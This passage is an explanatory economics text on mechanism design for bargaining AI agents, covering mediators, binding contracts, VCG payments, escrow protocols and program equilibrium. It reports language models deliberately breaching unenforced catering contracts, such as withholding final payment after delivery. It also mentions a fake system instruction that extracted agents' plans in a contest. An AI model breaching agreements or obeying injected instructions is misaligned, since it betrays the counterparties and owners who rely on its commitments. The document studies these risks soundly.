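Optimism can leave no split that both sides prefer to fighting. If each side is sure it will win, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies both. Two rational sides with the same information should estimate the same chances, so when their estimates conflict, at least one must know something the other doesn't. They could avoid the fight by sharing what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its strength.

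Fearon's other main explanation is that a side may be unable to promise to keep a deal. Suppose A has an even chance of winning today but will have an 80% chance next year, and fighting costs each side $10. They could split the $100 evenly now, but next year A could get $70 by fighting, so it would reopen the deal and leave B with at most $30. B can get $40 by fighting today, so it fights, although both would prefer a lasting even split. A mediator who only passes information between them can't fix this, because neither side is hiding anything.

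### When one side has a secret

Suppose again that A and B dispute $100 and fighting costs each of them $10. A wins with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.5 if it is weak, and only A knows which it is.

| | A's value for fighting | B's value for fighting | Splits both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is strong | $70 | $10 | A gets $70 to $90 |
| A is weak | $40 | $40 | A gets $40 to $60 |

B makes a single offer. If it offers $70, A always accepts and B keeps $30. If it offers $40, a weak A accepts and B keeps $60, but a strong A fights and B gets $10. When the chance of a strong A is s, the low offer earns B 60 − 50s dollars on average, which is more than $30 whenever s is below 0.6. At even odds it earns $35, so B offers $40, knowing that a strong A will fight. A strong A can't prevent the fight by saying it is strong, since a weak A would say the same.

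A third party could prevent these fights by proposing that A get $70. B would accept if its only alternative were to fight, because fighting an A of unknown strength is worth only $25 to B. But B earns $5 less this way than by making its own offer, so it has no reason to invite a third party.

If only one A in five is strong, this proposal fails. Fighting is now worth $34 to B on average, so it would refuse $30. A mediator who hears from A in confidence can still prevent most fights with the following plan:

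| A reports that it is | Mediator's response | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Recommends $70 for A, $30 for B | 80% |
| Strong | Quits, and the two fight | 20% |
| Weak | Recommends $70 for A, $30 for B | 40% |
| Weak | Recommends $60 for A, $40 for B | 60% |

When A is weak, it gets $64 on average by being honest. If it claims to be strong, it usually gets $70 but has to fight in one case in five, so its average is still $64 and it gains nothing by lying.

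The mediator's response also conceals A's weakness from B. When B hears the recommendation of $30, the odds are two to one that A is weak, and fighting is worth exactly $30 to B. If B knew that A was weak, it would refuse and fight, because fighting would be worth $40.

With this plan, the two sides fight in 4% of disputes, compared with 20% when B makes the offer. If the mediator instead passed A's report on to B, B would never leave a weak A more than $60. A strong A would then have to fight a third of the time to keep a weak A honest, so the two sides would fight in 6.7% of disputes. An arbitrator who could impose a settlement could award $64 to every weak A, but would still need fights in 4% of disputes to keep the reports honest.

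### When both sides have secrets

Hörner and colleagues proved that a mediator can do as well as an arbitrator in a model in which each side may be strong or weak. Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, worked out the best plan for a case they could test. Fighting shrinks a prize of $100 to $70. Equally strong sides share the $70, and a strong side takes all of it from a weak one. If each side is equally likely to be strong or weak, the mediator does the following:

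| Reports | Mediator's response |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Recommends an even split |
| One strong, one weak | Recommends $70 for the strong side with probability 5/8, otherwise an even split |
| Both strong | Recommends an even split half the time, otherwise quits |

The two sides make peace in 87.5% of disputes. A weak side averages $43.75 whether it tells the truth or claims to be strong. A strong side that hears "even split" can't tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. The opponent has a three-in-seven chance of being weak, so fighting is worth $50, the same as the split.

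An arbitrator would always award $62.50 to a strong side facing a weak one. A strong side wouldn't accept that from a mediator, because the amount would reveal that the opponent is weak, and the strong side could take $70 by fighting. So the mediator recommends $70 in some cases and $50 in others. The average is still $62.50, and a recommendation of $50 doesn't reveal that the opponent is weak.

If the two sides talk directly, they lose this advantage. Even if they let a public lottery decide when their talks break down, the best equilibrium in which both report truthfully brings peace in 80% of disputes. Two strong sides then have to fight four times out of five, instead of half the time, to make bluffing unprofitable.

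### What the result depends on

The mediator has to keep the reports confidential. Mediators often meet the parties separately and travel back and forth between them. *Shuttle diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) models this procedure.

The mediator must also be willing to quit. When both sides report that they are strong, an even split would benefit both, and a mediator who wanted peace in every case would recommend it. But if weak sides expected this, they would claim to be strong. Hörner and colleagues argue that mediators who cannot commit to quitting may do no better than direct talks. An arbitrator without that commitment does even worse in their model, because no arbitration plan would persuade both sides to take part. The two sides must also refrain from settling on their own after the mediator quits. This condition is hard for software agents to meet because they can reopen talks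 within seconds.

Hiding strength helps only for some priors. If a third of the sides are strong instead of half, a strong side would expect to gain too much by fighting to accept an even split when its opponent might be weak. The best mediator then conceals nothing and achieves peace in 78% of disputes, and direct talks with a public lottery can do equally well. Peace is less common than when half are strong because a bluffer is more likely to meet a weak opponent, so the mediator has to quit more often to deter bluffing.

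For mediation to help, the secret must also affect what the other side expects from a fight. Hörner and colleagues note that Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay found that mediation had no advantage when each side's secret was its own cost of fighting. An opponent's costs don't change a side's chance of winning, so hiding them doesn't help a mediator.

### Where an arbitrator does better

It is unusual for mediators to do as well as arbitrators. In the framework that Goltsman and colleagues use, binding rules can do much better than advice. In the earlier example from this framework, a supplier knows how many units a shop needs (up to 100) and always wants the shop to order 10 more than that.

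A binding rule could let the supplier's agent choose the order, up to a cap of 90 units. The order would then always be within 10 units of what the shop needs, and the typical error (the root mean square) would be about 9 units, compared with about 17 under the best mediator.

The shop has to commit in advance not to cut orders. Otherwise, when it sees an order for 60 units, it can work out that it needs only 50 and would rather reduce the order. A mediator can't solve this by hiding information, because the shop follows a recommendation only if it matches the shop's average need across the cases where it hears that recommendation. Orders that are nearly always 10 units too high don't match that average. Hiding information could help in the dispute because the strong side had to accept too little only in some cases, and the mediator could hide which ones.

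### The ceiling on mediation

Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof already assumes a coordinator whom both traders trust, who hears each in confidence and can enforce the result. A mediator without money or force has no powers beyond that coordinator's, so it can improve a bad negotiation at most to the second best, however skilled it is.

A mediator helps more when the agents would do worse without one. In the sealed-price game with values spread evenly from $0 to $100, a mediator could help agents stuck in an equilibrium with no gains, but not agents in the best equilibrium, which already reaches the second best.

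A mediator may also fall short of the second best, because it can't stop the traders from bargaining on after it recommends no deal.

A mediator that follows the second-best rules could make things worse for agents that bargain less aggressively than theory predicts. The language models in Bergemann and colleagues' price tournament, for example, closed more deals than those rules would have allowed. A mediator should follow such rules only if the agents would otherwise exploit one another, and a designer can't easily tell from a few friendly negotiations whether they would.

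### A test with people

Casella and colleagues tested the plan for strong and weak sides with 144 participants, mostly students. A computer acted as mediator, and its rules stayed on a screen everyone could see. The participants also played the same game with direct messages and with another participant as mediator.

People were more honest with the computer mediator than with their opponents. When half the players were strong, 57% of weak players admitted their weakness to the mediator, while 31% admitted it directly to an opponent. When a third were strong, the figures were 64% and 30%. But peace was no more common with the computer mediator than with direct messages, and it was somewhat less common with human mediators.

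One reason is that the best plan leaves strong players exactly indifferent between an even split and a fight. Suppose one weak player in ten falsely claims to be strong. A strong player who hears "even split" is then slightly more likely to be facing a weak opponent, and fighting is worth $50.28 instead of $50. If all strong players then refuse even splits, the chance of peace falls from 87.5% to about 53%. Refusals in the experiment were less common than this reasoning predicts, but common enough to cancel the benefit of mediation. Each mistake generally cost the player who made it little, but together the mistakes caused many fights.

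Software agents trained to maximise profit might be more sensitive to a difference of 28 cents than students are. A designer could make the plan more robust by recommending an even split to unequal sides 30% of the time instead of 37.5%, and to two strong sides 44% of the time instead of 50%. If everyone were honest, the rate of peace would fall only to 86%. Strong players would still do best to accept even splits if up to about a fifth of weak players lied, but in the experiment more than a quarter did.

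### Language models as mediators

*Who Should Know What?* tested language models as mediators between two agents that each held units of two resources and valued them differently. The agents either negotiated directly or received a single proposal from a third copy of the same model, instructed to maximise the two agents' total gains. A proposed trade went ahead only if both agents privately accepted it. The experiment covered four models and 30 markets in which one agent had more opportunity to increase its own gain at a greater loss to the other.

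When the mediator knew both agents' exact values, its proposals came close to the largest possible total gain. When it knew only how each agent ranked the resources, or nothing about their preferences, the agents did better by talking directly. They could learn from each other's offers, while the mediator had to propose a trade without asking questions.

In direct negotiation, by contrast, all four models achieved larger total gains when each agent knew only the other's ranking than when it knew the exact values. In the study's larger set of 90 markets, agents running on GPT-6 Sol captured 98% of the possible gains with rankings and 91% with exact values. With exact values, they also made more counteroffers that gained them less than the other agent lost. Giving these details only to a mediator therefore lets the mediator use them to find a good trade without helping either agent exploit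 the other. The comparison is loose, though, because the mediator also had a different goal from the agents and followed a different procedure.

The mediator in this experiment received the true values, so the agents had no chance to lie to it. The near-perfect results are therefore consistent with the limit on mediation. They show that a language model can find a good trade once it has the facts, but the theorem concerns the losses that arise when a mediator must get those facts from agents that gain by misreporting them.

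In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), a language model collected the information itself, though from people. Participants negotiated the sale of a web domain in pairs. In half of the experiment, after a pair agreed on a deal, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and the seller separately and proposed a revised contract. The original deal stood unless both accepted the revision.

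Both sides accepted the model's proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. The proposal kept the original price in 73 pairs. The model instead added terms that the participants had rarely thought of, such as payment dates and who would handle the transfer. Participants who had the mediator rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those who didn't.

The timing may explain why people were willing to talk. A buyer with an urgent product launch hides the deadline while the price is being negotiated, because the seller could use it to demand more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can reveal the deadline and ask for a quick transfer at little risk. Earlier software for improving finished deals achieved less. Yang and Nyarko cite a study in which only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient agreement improved it. In those systems, people had to state their preferences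 as numbers and reopen the negotiation themselves.

The experiment measured satisfaction, not money gained, and some of the increase may come from the attention of an interviewer or from hearing that a proposal benefits both sides. The mediator also joined only after a deal, so it could not help when private price limits prevented a sale. If agents knew in advance that a mediator would join, they might bargain differently in the first round, for example by holding back a concession to trade later.

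### Mediators that act for those who delegate

Another kind of mediator acts for agents that choose to hand their decisions over to it, instead of making recommendations. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz analysed such mediators in 2009. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation between language models, includes them and has each agent design and propose one.

A mediator can solve the dilemma from the split-the-difference game, in which owners earn more if both agents are candid ($8.33 per meeting) than if both exaggerate ($7.03), but each gains by exaggerating. Suppose the mediator reports true values when both owners delegate to it, but exaggerates for an owner who delegates alone. If the other owner delegates, staying out lowers one's earnings from $8.33 to at most $7.03. If the other owner doesn't, delegating doesn't lower one's earnings, because the mediator exaggerates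 as effectively as one's own agent would.

If both owners delegate, the agents make every beneficial deal. This requires the mediator to see the true values, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem. If the mediator had to ask for the values, an agent could delegate and then report a false one. The owners also have to decide whether to delegate before they know what the item is worth to them. A seller who already knows that the item is worth $0 to it would earn $25 on average by delegating, but $28.13 if both sides exaggerated, so it would not delegate.

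A mediator can also intervene earlier, when owners choose their agents. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) give an example in *Position* in which two owners choose between a cheap and an expensive model, and one of them can also add a tool that improves its bargaining position. When each owner follows its own interest, their total payoff is 7.80. If the platform bans the tool, the total rises to 8.47, but the payoff of the owner who loses the tool falls slightly, from 3.90 to 3.85, and the other owner gets all of the gain.

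Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, later applied the idea to recorded bargaining between 13 language models, treating the average results of each pairing as the owners' payoffs. Limiting both owners to a selection of Google's Gemini models raised total welfare by about 11% over the equilibrium with free choice. But if the platform also allowed one older Gemini model, a second equilibrium appeared in which both owners chose it and did worse than with no restriction.

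A mediator that recommended particular pairs of models and gave vouchers to owners who followed the advice raised welfare by about 30%. The vouchers cost about 10% of the original welfare, so the mediator needs outside money. Both figures rest on the assumption that the platform knows how each pairing will perform.

### What makes a mediator trustworthy

A mediator that knows both sides' secrets could do a lot of damage by favouring one side. It could also have subtler conflicts of interest. A platform that earns a fee for each completed deal has a reason not to quit when the plan requires it, and one that sells its own models has a reason to restrict owners to those models. Yang and Nyarko discuss a similar objection to treating digital platforms as fiduciaries, which is that a company cannot be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Defenders reply that the law already governs people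 who owe duties to several parties. The conflict was weaker in the domain experiment, where the mediator served two people in one transaction and made no money from their information.

A language model may also give secrets away. The fake system instruction that got agents to reveal their plans in Vaccaro and colleagues' contest would be even more useful against a mediator that knows both sides' limits. One precaution is to have a separate copy of the model interview each side and pass only a short, structured report to an ordinary program. For the disputes described above, the program would need only the two reports, a small table of probabilities and a source of random numbers. It would also quit whenever the table required it, while a language model trained to be agreeable might propose another compromise.

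Madmon and Tennenholtz recommend that mediators explain their interventions to build trust. A mediator that works by hiding a party's weakness can publish its rules, as Casella and colleagues did, but it can't explain each recommendation without revealing what it has to hide. The parties also can't tell from a single case whether it followed the rules, because an even split is consistent with every combination of reports. An independent auditor with confidential access to many cases could check whether each recommendation occurred as often as the published rules require.

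## Rules that bind agents before they know their stakes

An enforced mechanism can keep an agent from walking away, which a mediator cannot do. This matters most when agents join before they know their own values. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem assumes that each agent can stay out after learning its value. Two companies could instead sign an agreement in January that covers orders neither can yet foresee, or a platform could require owners to accept its rules before they list anything. If such an agreement binds, the agents can make every beneficial deal without outside money.

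### Charging each agent for its effect on the other

d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979), worked out payments that achieve this. An agent exaggerates because it ignores what its report does to the other side. Their rules charge it for the harm its report causes, or pay it for the benefit, averaged over all the values the other agent might have.

Suppose both values are spread evenly from $0 to $100 and the item changes hands whenever the buyer reports the higher value. The payment then has three parts:

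- A buyer that reports $80 takes the item from 80% of sellers, who value it at $40 on average. The report costs the seller $32 on average, so the buyer pays $32.
- A seller that reports $60 gives the item to 40% of buyers, who value it at $80 on average. The report is worth $32 to the buyer on average, so the buyer pays another $32.
- The seller returns a fixed $25, which makes the two sides equally well off on average.

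Altogether, the buyer pays the seller $25 + (v₂² − v₁²)/200, where v₂ is the buyer's value and v₁ the seller's. In this example, that is $39. The formula applies even when there is no sale.

If the buyer who values the item at $80 reports $80, it gets the item 80% of the time. This is worth $64 on average, and the buyer pays $32 for its report, leaving $32. If it reported $70, it would get the item 70% of the time and pay $24.50, leaving $31.50. Reporting $90 also leaves $31.50. The rest of the payment doesn't depend on the buyer's report, so the buyer does best on average by reporting its true value.

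Before it learns its value, each side expects to gain $8.33 per meeting, and together they get the first-best gains of $16.67. In the best equilibrium of the split-the-difference game, each would expect $7.03. Binding the agents in advance therefore adds $2.60 per meeting to their combined gains.

The payments depend on the prior, so everyone has to know it. The basic version also needs independent values, a condition that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call very restrictive. They show that some correlation is allowed if each agent has a finite list of possible values.

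### Who would leave

Once the agents know their values, a buyer with value v₂ expects to gain v₂²/200 − $8.33, and a seller with value v₁ expects to gain (100 − v₁)²/200 − $8.33. Buyers with values below about $41 and sellers with values above about $59 therefore expect to lose and would leave if they could. The buyer with a value of $80 expects to gain $23.67, but the seller with a value of $60 expects to lose 33 cents.

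A buyer with a value of $0 and a seller with a value of $100 lose the most. Neither will ever trade, but each expects to pay $8.33. Their combined loss of $16.67 equals the subsidy that voluntary trade would need. In effect, enforcement makes the reluctant agents pay the information rents that an outsider would otherwise cover.

If the reluctant agents can leave, others will want to leave too. A $50 seller expects to gain $4.17 when every buyer stays. If the buyers below $41 leave and the rest still report honestly, the seller no longer receives their payments and expects to lose $2.07.

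Enforcement must also hold agents to individual trades that lose them money. The $60 seller must hand over its item for $39. Even a $50 seller, which expects to gain on average, gets only $44.50 from an $80 buyer. An *escrow*, in which a third party holds money or goods until conditions are met, could secure these payments. The seller would deposit the item and $25, and the buyer would deposit $75, before either knew how much the item was worth to it.

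Repeated dealing can partly replace an enforcer. Suppose the agents draw new values for each meeting and an agent that leaves can never trade again. A buyer with a value of $0 then gives up $8.33 now to keep an expected $8.33 from every later meeting, which is worthwhile if its discount factor is at least 0.5. If agents that leave can go back to splitting the difference, staying is worth only $1.30 more per meeting than leaving, and the discount factor has to be at least 0.87.

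### Honesty whatever the other agent does

Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments make it best for each agent to report its true value whatever the other reports, so nobody needs to know the prior. In the simplest version, an outsider charges the buyer the seller's reported value and pays the seller the buyer's reported value. If the seller values the good at $30 and the buyer values it at $90, the outsider collects $30 and pays out $90, so it has to cover the $60 difference.

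Other versions add fees that don't depend on the agent's own report. As d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet explain, earlier work showed that every efficient mechanism with this strong form of honesty has this structure, and that its budget generally can't balance for every set of reports.

The agents could cover the average deficit by paying before they learn their values. In the uniform case, the deficit averages $16.67 per meeting, so a platform could charge each side an entry fee of $8.33. Each type would then expect the same profit as under d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's rules, so the same types would want to leave. The platform would keep $16.67 when no sale took place and lose $43.33 on the sale between the $30 seller and the $90 buyer.

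The platform in effect acts as an insurer. *Efficiency with(out) intermediation in repeated bilateral trade* (2022) describes budget balance as a limit on the insurance or outside subsidies available to agents, and distinguishes budgets that balance on average from those that balance every time. A platform with thousands of meetings a day could operate with a budget that balances only on average. Where nobody can act as insurer, designers have to give up something else. *Enabling Novel Interconnection Agreements with Path-Aware Networking Architectures* (2021), which designs a way for internet networks to bargain with each other, rules out VCG payments because no government would cover the deficit, and accepts less than full efficiency instead.

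VCG payments are also vulnerable to fraud. If a seller claims a value of $0 and a buyer claims $100, the platform pays out $100, whatever the item is worth. Someone who secretly controls both agents could do this repeatedly. Rules with a balanced budget don't have this weakness, because money only moves between the two agents.

A language model might not be honest even when honesty is its best strategy. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), two small models bid under the same rules, which made honest bids optimal. Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value in all 30 trials, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in only one. The item still went to the right bidder every time because Llama 3.1 8B's errors were too small to change the result.

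### Who owns the item at the start

Another way to avoid the impossibility is to change the item's ownership before the negotiation. Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that partners who each own a share of an asset can often give it to whoever values it most, voluntarily and without outside money.

Suppose two firms each own half of a reserved block of computing time, and only one of them can use it. Each firm's agent names a price for the whole block. The agent with the higher price takes the block and pays the other agent half the average of the two prices. If values for the whole block are spread evenly from $0 to $100, then in one equilibrium each agent names $16.67 plus two thirds of its value. An agent with a value of $60 names $56.67, and one with a value of $80 names $70. The second agent gets the block and pays $31.67 for a half worth $40 to it. The first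 agent receives that payment for a half worth $30 to it.

Both agents misstate their values, but they use the same formula, so the block still goes to the firm that values it more. An ordinary seller always wants a higher price and an ordinary buyer always wants a lower one. A half-owner doesn't know whether it will buy or sell, so it has less reason to exaggerate in either direction. Even after a firm learns its value, it expects to gain at least $4.17 from taking part, whatever that value is.

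Division can be voluntary and efficient even when the shares are unequal. If values are evenly spread, the smaller share can be as low as 21%. As one share approaches 100%, the problem and the subsidy it requires approach those of Myerson and Satterthwaite.

Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, extended the analysis to two assets. They asked whether any priors allow efficient trade that is voluntary and needs no outside money:

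| | One agent owns both | Each agent owns one |
|---|---|---|
| Different assets, worth more as a pair than separately | No | Yes |
| Different assets, worth less as a pair than separately | Yes | No |
| Identical assets | No | Yes |

For example, suppose a product needs two patents, each owned by a different firm. Neither patent alone is ever worth more than $30 to its owner, but at least one firm always values the pair at $60 or more. Combining the patents then creates enough value to cover both firms' information rents.

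The finding that efficient trade is possible when a single owner holds different assets is more fragile. It relies on cases in which the owner is better off with one asset than with both, perhaps because the assets are patents with maintenance fees. If the owner could discard the asset it didn't want, efficient trade would again be impossible.

Owners of AI agents could sometimes choose the starting shares themselves, for instance when they buy computing capacity together. They would have to choose before they knew who would need it most, because a firm that already expected to need all the capacity would ask for a larger share.

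### Contracts compared with other ways to cooperate

Researchers have begun to test whether language models can use binding agreements. *CoopEval* compares contracts to mediators, repetition and reputation in four games where a player gains by not cooperating while others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the cooperator gets none.

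In the contract version, each model proposes payments that depend on what the players do. The players vote on the proposals, and the winning contract takes effect only if all of them accept it. A contract that makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 2 points solves the prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating then earns 2 points whatever the other player does, and defecting earns only 1.

The six participants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation they achieved. The second column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

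| | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 23% | – |
| Reputation, with partners' own record only | 32% | – |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all of these mechanisms except the simpler form of reputation can support full cooperation in the same strong kind of equilibrium, so the differences in results come from how the models used them. Contracts did better than mediators partly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator the players had chosen. With contracts, one good proposal was often enough for everyone. After users switch, repetition does almost as well as a contract without needing an enforcer.

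A contract can also move money from one player to another. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of what it would have earned under full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was sometimes too generous, earned 56%.

All players in these games know each other's payoffs, so the results show that models can write and accept useful binding promises, but not that contracts overcome the losses caused by private values.

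The requirement that everyone accept the contract also matters, because players who can bind themselves separately will choose promises that serve their own interests. According to *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025), earlier work found games with efficient outcomes in which every equilibrium becomes inefficient once players can make binding payment promises. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) studies an adviser and a decision-maker who can each promise payments. If both commit at the same time, they can end up worse off in total than in any equilibrium without promises. If the adviser commits first, this can't happen, but full efficiency may be impossible. If the decision-maker commits first, full efficiency is always possible but not guaranteed.

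### Promises, prose and code

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested how the form of a contract affects cooperation. Two copies of the same model crossed a board of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each move. One player had red chips and the other had blue, so on many boards at least one needed the other's help. Players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to keep these promises. The six models broke 32% of their promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B.

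In some versions, the players could first negotiate a contract that the game then enforced:

| | Share of the maximum joint score | Games in which both reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 77% | 60% |
| Contract in plain language, covering moves | 75% | 57% |
| Contract in code, sharing points at the end | 78% | 62% |
| Contract in code, covering moves | 89% | 79% |

A language model enforced the plain-language contracts by rereading the negotiation before each move. Only three of its 1,155 approvals were wrong, so these errors don't explain the poor result. On boards where both players needed help, the contracts covered about 1.3 squares per player, although each player needed two. Players with a code contract usually made further deals to fill the gap, but players with a plain-language contract made fewer, often because they assumed the contract was enough.

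Private information still affected the terms of enforced contracts. On boards where only one player needed help, Wyse and colleagues had copies of GPT-4.1 negotiate over points with and without seeing each other's position. The stronger player gained a net 12.9 points when it could see how much the other depended on it, and 5.1 when it could not.

### When nobody enforces the contract

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had newer models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol) negotiate 11-week catering contracts that nobody enforced. Only the customer knew what each dish was worth to it, and only the supplier knew the risks of price rises, spoilage and lost deliveries.

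The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but 15% of the contracts left at least one side worse off than no deal. The models did worst when supply was very uncertain. In one such setting, only three of the nine model pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. The models also left out clauses covering delivery shortfalls unless their instructions told them to consider such clauses.

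The researchers tested whether the models would keep a contract by giving them a ready-made one and a partner that complied as long as they did. The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. The rate was highest for GPT-5.6 Sol as the customer, which typically withheld the last payment once it had all the food. This earned it about 6% more than a customer that kept to the contract. Making the contracts easier to fulfil did not reduce breaches. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94% of customers' breaches and 56% of suppliers' as deliberate.

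Breaches fell to between 3% and 13% when the prompt included an instruction not to breach first or a statement that the models would deal with the same partner again. But the models earned less, and as suppliers they did substantially worse than a program that complied in the most profitable way. An owner who cares only about profit would leave such language out of the prompt, so the other side has good reason to want outside enforcement.

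### What binds agents' deals today

The oldest means of enforcement is contract law. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, lets software agents form a contract even if no person has reviewed its terms. The other side can sue an agent's owner, if it can find out who that is, although *The Agent Economy* (2026) objects that courts are no use against agents because nobody can sue a program. A lawsuit isn't worth filing over a $20 gain, so courts matter mainly for large contracts.

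In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a user signs a mandate, which is a digital record of what an agent may buy. The signature makes it hard for the user to deny later that they authorized a purchase, but it doesn't make the seller deliver.

Escrow also covers delivery. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, payment protocols such as AP2 support escrow through a *smart contract*, a program that runs on a blockchain. The contract locks the money until both sides confirm the deal is complete. A customer like GPT-5.6 Sol could still refuse to confirm after receiving the goods, so the Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP) adds an evaluator, a third agent that checks the work before the money moves. *AESP* (2026) demonstrates a similar arrangement for a grocery delivery. The agents negotiate, both sides sign the result, and a separate escrow contract acts on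 it. Spending limits constrain the agents, and a person reviews the first large order.

These tools are still new and don't fit together well. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) notes that agents' transactions have no standard rules for settlement, and proposes a set covering escrow, collateral, claims and refunds.

Most of these tools take effect only after two agents have agreed on a deal. They can make a buyer pay the $70 it promised, but they don't recover the sales lost because each side knows only its own value. To recover those sales, the owners would have to put money and goods in escrow before they knew what a deal was worth to them. Existing escrow programs could probably handle such deposits, but an owner could wait until it knew its value and then join only if it expected to gain. A standing agreement that covers many future orders makes this selective joining harder.

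### What enforcement costs

In the uniform case, binding agents in advance gains at most $2.60 per meeting over the best voluntary rules. The average payment under d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's rules is $25, so a fee of about 10% would cancel the benefit. In the ACP system, for example, the escrow contract deducts platform and evaluator fees before it pays the provider (*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, 2026). Enforcement is worth more when a breach would destroy most of a deal's value.

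An enforcer can also be corrupt. *SoK* warns that a provider could bribe the evaluator to approve bad work, or that one person could secretly control both. An attacker could also create many false evaluators to make it more likely that one is chosen. A dishonest evaluator can also reject good work. Every ACP job settles through the same escrow contract, so a flaw in its code could affect all of them.

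Even an honest enforcer holds agents to their mistakes. Strictly enforcing the catering contracts would have bound the agents to the 15% that left one side worse off. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that owners approve large or irreversible deals, and that contracts name an arbitrator and allow time to cancel. It notes that disputes and cancellations move only at human speed, and by then agents may have made further deals that depend on the original one.

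A right to cancel also undoes some of what enforcement achieves. It protects the owner of an agent that misread a contract, but it lets the $60 seller out when it learns that it has to sell for $39. An arbitrator could allow cancellation only for proven errors, such as a miscalculated cost, but would then have to tell an honest mistake from regret. The evidence is often the agent's private value, which only its owner can supply.

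## Agents that can prove their goals or bind themselves in code

A seller who would take $60 can bargain exactly like one who would take $70, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof depends on the buyer being unable to tell them apart. A buyer can't read a human seller's mind but could, at least in principle, be given a software agent's code to read. If the code also showed what the agent wants, the theorem's assumption that valuations are private would fail.

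### Programs that read each other

In a prisoner's dilemma played once with the payoffs from the contract experiments (2 points each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the other if only one defects), each player does better by defecting. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), the players submit programs instead of moves, and each program can read the other's text before it chooses. One program cooperates if the other's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

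If both players submit this program, each gets 2 points. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. This pair of programs is called a *program equilibrium*. The players don't need a court or repeated play to enforce cooperation, because each program does only what its text specifies.

Tennenholtz proved that this works in any game, for any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. Such outcomes can be lopsided. In the dilemma above, two programs could commit the players to a plan in which one always cooperates and the other defects 40% of the time, for average payoffs of 1.2 and 2.4.

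Comparing texts is fragile, since one extra space keeps two otherwise identical programs from matching. Later designs examine what the other program does. One of them, DupocBot, defects unless it finds a proof, within a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies cooperate if the length limit is large enough, even though each needs a proof about the other. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem, under which a system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true" can prove the statement itself.

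*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) stresses that small changes to such programs can have surprising effects. CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule and cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, even though its rule sounds friendlier. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled what happens when CupodBot meets DupocBot. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite choices. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, because it would first have to prove that the defector will cooperate, and a false statement can't be proved. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

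Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight programs in which the more successful ones spread. When the programs could read each other fully, every population ended in complete cooperation, although mutual defection was also an equilibrium. The result depends somewhat on which programs take part. With ten programs, 97.5% of populations reached complete cooperation.

### Revealing a secret only to a safe partner

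Players in the prisoner's dilemma know each other's payoffs. Françoise Forges showed in 2013 what agents with private information can achieve if their programs can react to one another but can't prove anything about that information. The outcomes must still be incentive compatible, so the limit on bargaining remains. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, by Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, programs can truthfully reveal a private value, and can examine the other program before deciding whether to reveal it.

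For a buyer and a seller, the construction works like this:

1. Each agent learns its own value and submits a program. The programs can examine each other, but not yet the values.
2. If both are the agreed program, each reveals its agent's value to the other. The disclosure is verifiable, so a $60 seller cannot reveal $70.
3. The programs carry out the agreed outcome, for instance a sale at the midpoint whenever the buyer's value is higher.
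4. If one agent has submitted a different program, the other reveals nothing to it and refuses to trade.

With values spread evenly from $0 to $100, the agents then make every beneficial sale and gain the full $16.67 per meeting. The $60 seller expects to gain $4 and the $80 buyer $16. In the earlier analysis, the $60 seller needed an information rent of $8 to report honestly in a fully efficient market. Here $4 is enough, because the seller can't pretend that the item is worth more to it than $60.

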